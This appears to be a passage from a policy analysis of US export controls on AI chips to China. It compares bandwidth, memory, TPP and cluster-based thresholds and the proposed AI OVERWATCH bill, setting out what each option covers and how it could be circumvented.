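Grunewald and Akula would set controls according to the best chips that China can make in large numbers, because refusing to sell anything worse achieves little. This principle could justify raising or lowering a limit. In 2026 it would put the bandwidth limit at about 1,600 GB/s, which matches Huawei's 950PR, a chip the company will make about 750,000 of. The existing limit of 1,400 GB/s is slightly stricter. Huawei's 950DT reaches 4,000 GB/s, but the company will make only about 320,000 of them, so the principle does not yet support lifting controls on the H20, though it might within two years.

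### The same chips under every option

The table applies each option separately, as if it were the only rule. It ignores exemptions unless the row mentions them.

| Option | H100, H200, Rubin | H20 | Groq 3 LPU | Ordinary products covered | How a designer or buyer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090 unchanged | All | No | Yes | RTX 5090 | TPP just under 2,400 on a large die |
| DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s | All | Yes | No | RTX 5090, fast workstation cards, Xeon Max | 1,398 GB/s, or SRAM |
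| Packaged with controlled HBM | All | Yes | No | Xeon Max | GDDR or LPDDR memory |
| 1,400 GB/s, counting all SRAM | All | Yes | Yes | Nearly every modern processor | Dispute which SRAM counts |
| Capacity of 80 GB per chip | All | Yes | No | 96 GB workstation cards, M3 Ultra | More chips with less memory |
| Links of 600 GB/s | All | Yes | Yes | Network switches | Links of 400 GB/s |
| Links of 1,100 GB/s | Rubin only | No | Yes | Network switches | Links of 900 GB/s |
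| AI OVERWATCH licence, with exemptions | All | Yes | Yes | Possibly network switches | 1,398 GB/s and low TPP, or non-data-centre marketing |
| AI OVERWATCH ban, with exemptions | Rubin only | No | Yes | None of these | Low TPP with very fast HBM |
| Tighter HBM controls | None | No | No | None | Chinese HBM, or other memory |
| Register clusters above 16 H100s or 1,280 GB of HBM | From 17, 10 and 2 chips | From 14 chips | From 27 chips | Small inference clusters | Separate sites, or memory other than HBM |
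| Cap of 12,000,000 TPP | From 758, 758 and 86 chips | From 5,068 chips, if it counts | From 1,250 chips | Large commercial chatbots | Unlinked data centres |
| Remote-access rule for listed chips | All | No | Yes | Ordinary cloud customers | Rent unlisted chips |

Only two single-measure options, the DRAM limit and the HBM test, cover the H20 without also covering a whole class of ordinary electronics, and both miss the LPU. Congress addresses this by combining the DRAM limit with the existing arithmetic limits, which cover the LPU. The combination still misses a chip that has a TPP under 2,400, uses SRAM for memory and has links slower than 1,100 GB/s.

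### What each option costs and how long it lasts

Officials can check DRAM bandwidth almost as easily as TPP. They multiply the width of the memory connection by its data rate, and a laboratory can confirm the result with a simple test. Memory capacity is even easier to check. SRAM bandwidth is harder because it has no standard definition, and rules on use are harder because they require inspections or a customer's records. Firmware sets DRAM speed, as it does link speed, so a seller could ship a card at 1,398 GB/s that a buyer can run faster. The rule should therefore count the highest speed the hardware supports.

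HBM controls and large quantity caps burden ordinary buyers least. A per-chip bandwidth limit burdens them little today because of the exemptions, but the burden will grow as more products for ordinary customers exceed a fixed limit of 1,400 GB/s. The RTX 5090 has 78% more bandwidth than its predecessor, the RTX 4090, and server processors are also getting faster memory.

AI OVERWATCH would make that threshold hard to change. BIS could change the figures only 24 months after the Commerce Department gave Congress a required AI strategy (18 months in the House version), and would need a majority vote of an interagency committee. If the strategy arrived in mid-2027, the earliest change would be in mid-2029. BIS could tighten the rules before then, because the bill covers whatever 3A090 lists, but it could not loosen them. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970, with 14.4 TB/s of bandwidth, in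 late 2028. American companies could then still need a licence, and a notice to Congress, to sell China a chip with a tenth of the Ascend 970's bandwidth.

The effect on inference capacity is harder to predict. If Beijing lets in the RTX Pro 5500s that Chinese companies have ordered, and the cards run close to the 1,400 GB/s limit, they could supply about 30% more bandwidth than the H20s that the April 2025 letter seems to have stopped. The per-chip limit would then have replaced fast chips with a larger number of slower ones without reducing total bandwidth.

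### Objections to any limit on single chips

That example supports the main objection, that buyers can get around a per-chip limit by buying more chips. The objection is stronger for inference than for training, because copies of a model don't need to work together. Supporters of limits can reply that smaller chips cost more to house, power and connect, and that large models have to spread over more of them, so the extra communication slows each answer. This reply works well for a model with a trillion parameters but poorly for one that fits on a single card. A total cap on both TPP and DRAM bandwidth would answer the objection more directly, but Washington can only apply one where it can count the chips, as in a licensed shipment or a foreign data centre.

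Nvidia has designed products around the link, TPP and bandwidth limits in turn. AI OVERWATCH would address this with a clause covering any product "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to a listed one. The clause would let BIS act against a chip that sits 2 GB/s below a limit. It would also leave exporters unsure whether a chip was legal until officials decided, and numerical thresholds exist to remove that uncertainty. Letters to individual companies have the same advantage and drawback.

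A third objection is that a chip's usefulness depends on more than its datasheet. Storing weights in 4 bits halves the traffic from memory, and DeepSeek's compressed cache shifts work from memory to arithmetic. An LPU is nearly useless for a large model by itself but very useful beside chips with more memory. Any fixed measure will therefore rank some chips wrongly. TPP has this defect too, yet it has separated strong training chips from weak ones for three years, so a rough measure can be good enough if officials revise it often. The two-year freeze in AI OVERWATCH would prevent them from revising the bandwidth limits, where software is changing the value of a chip fastest.
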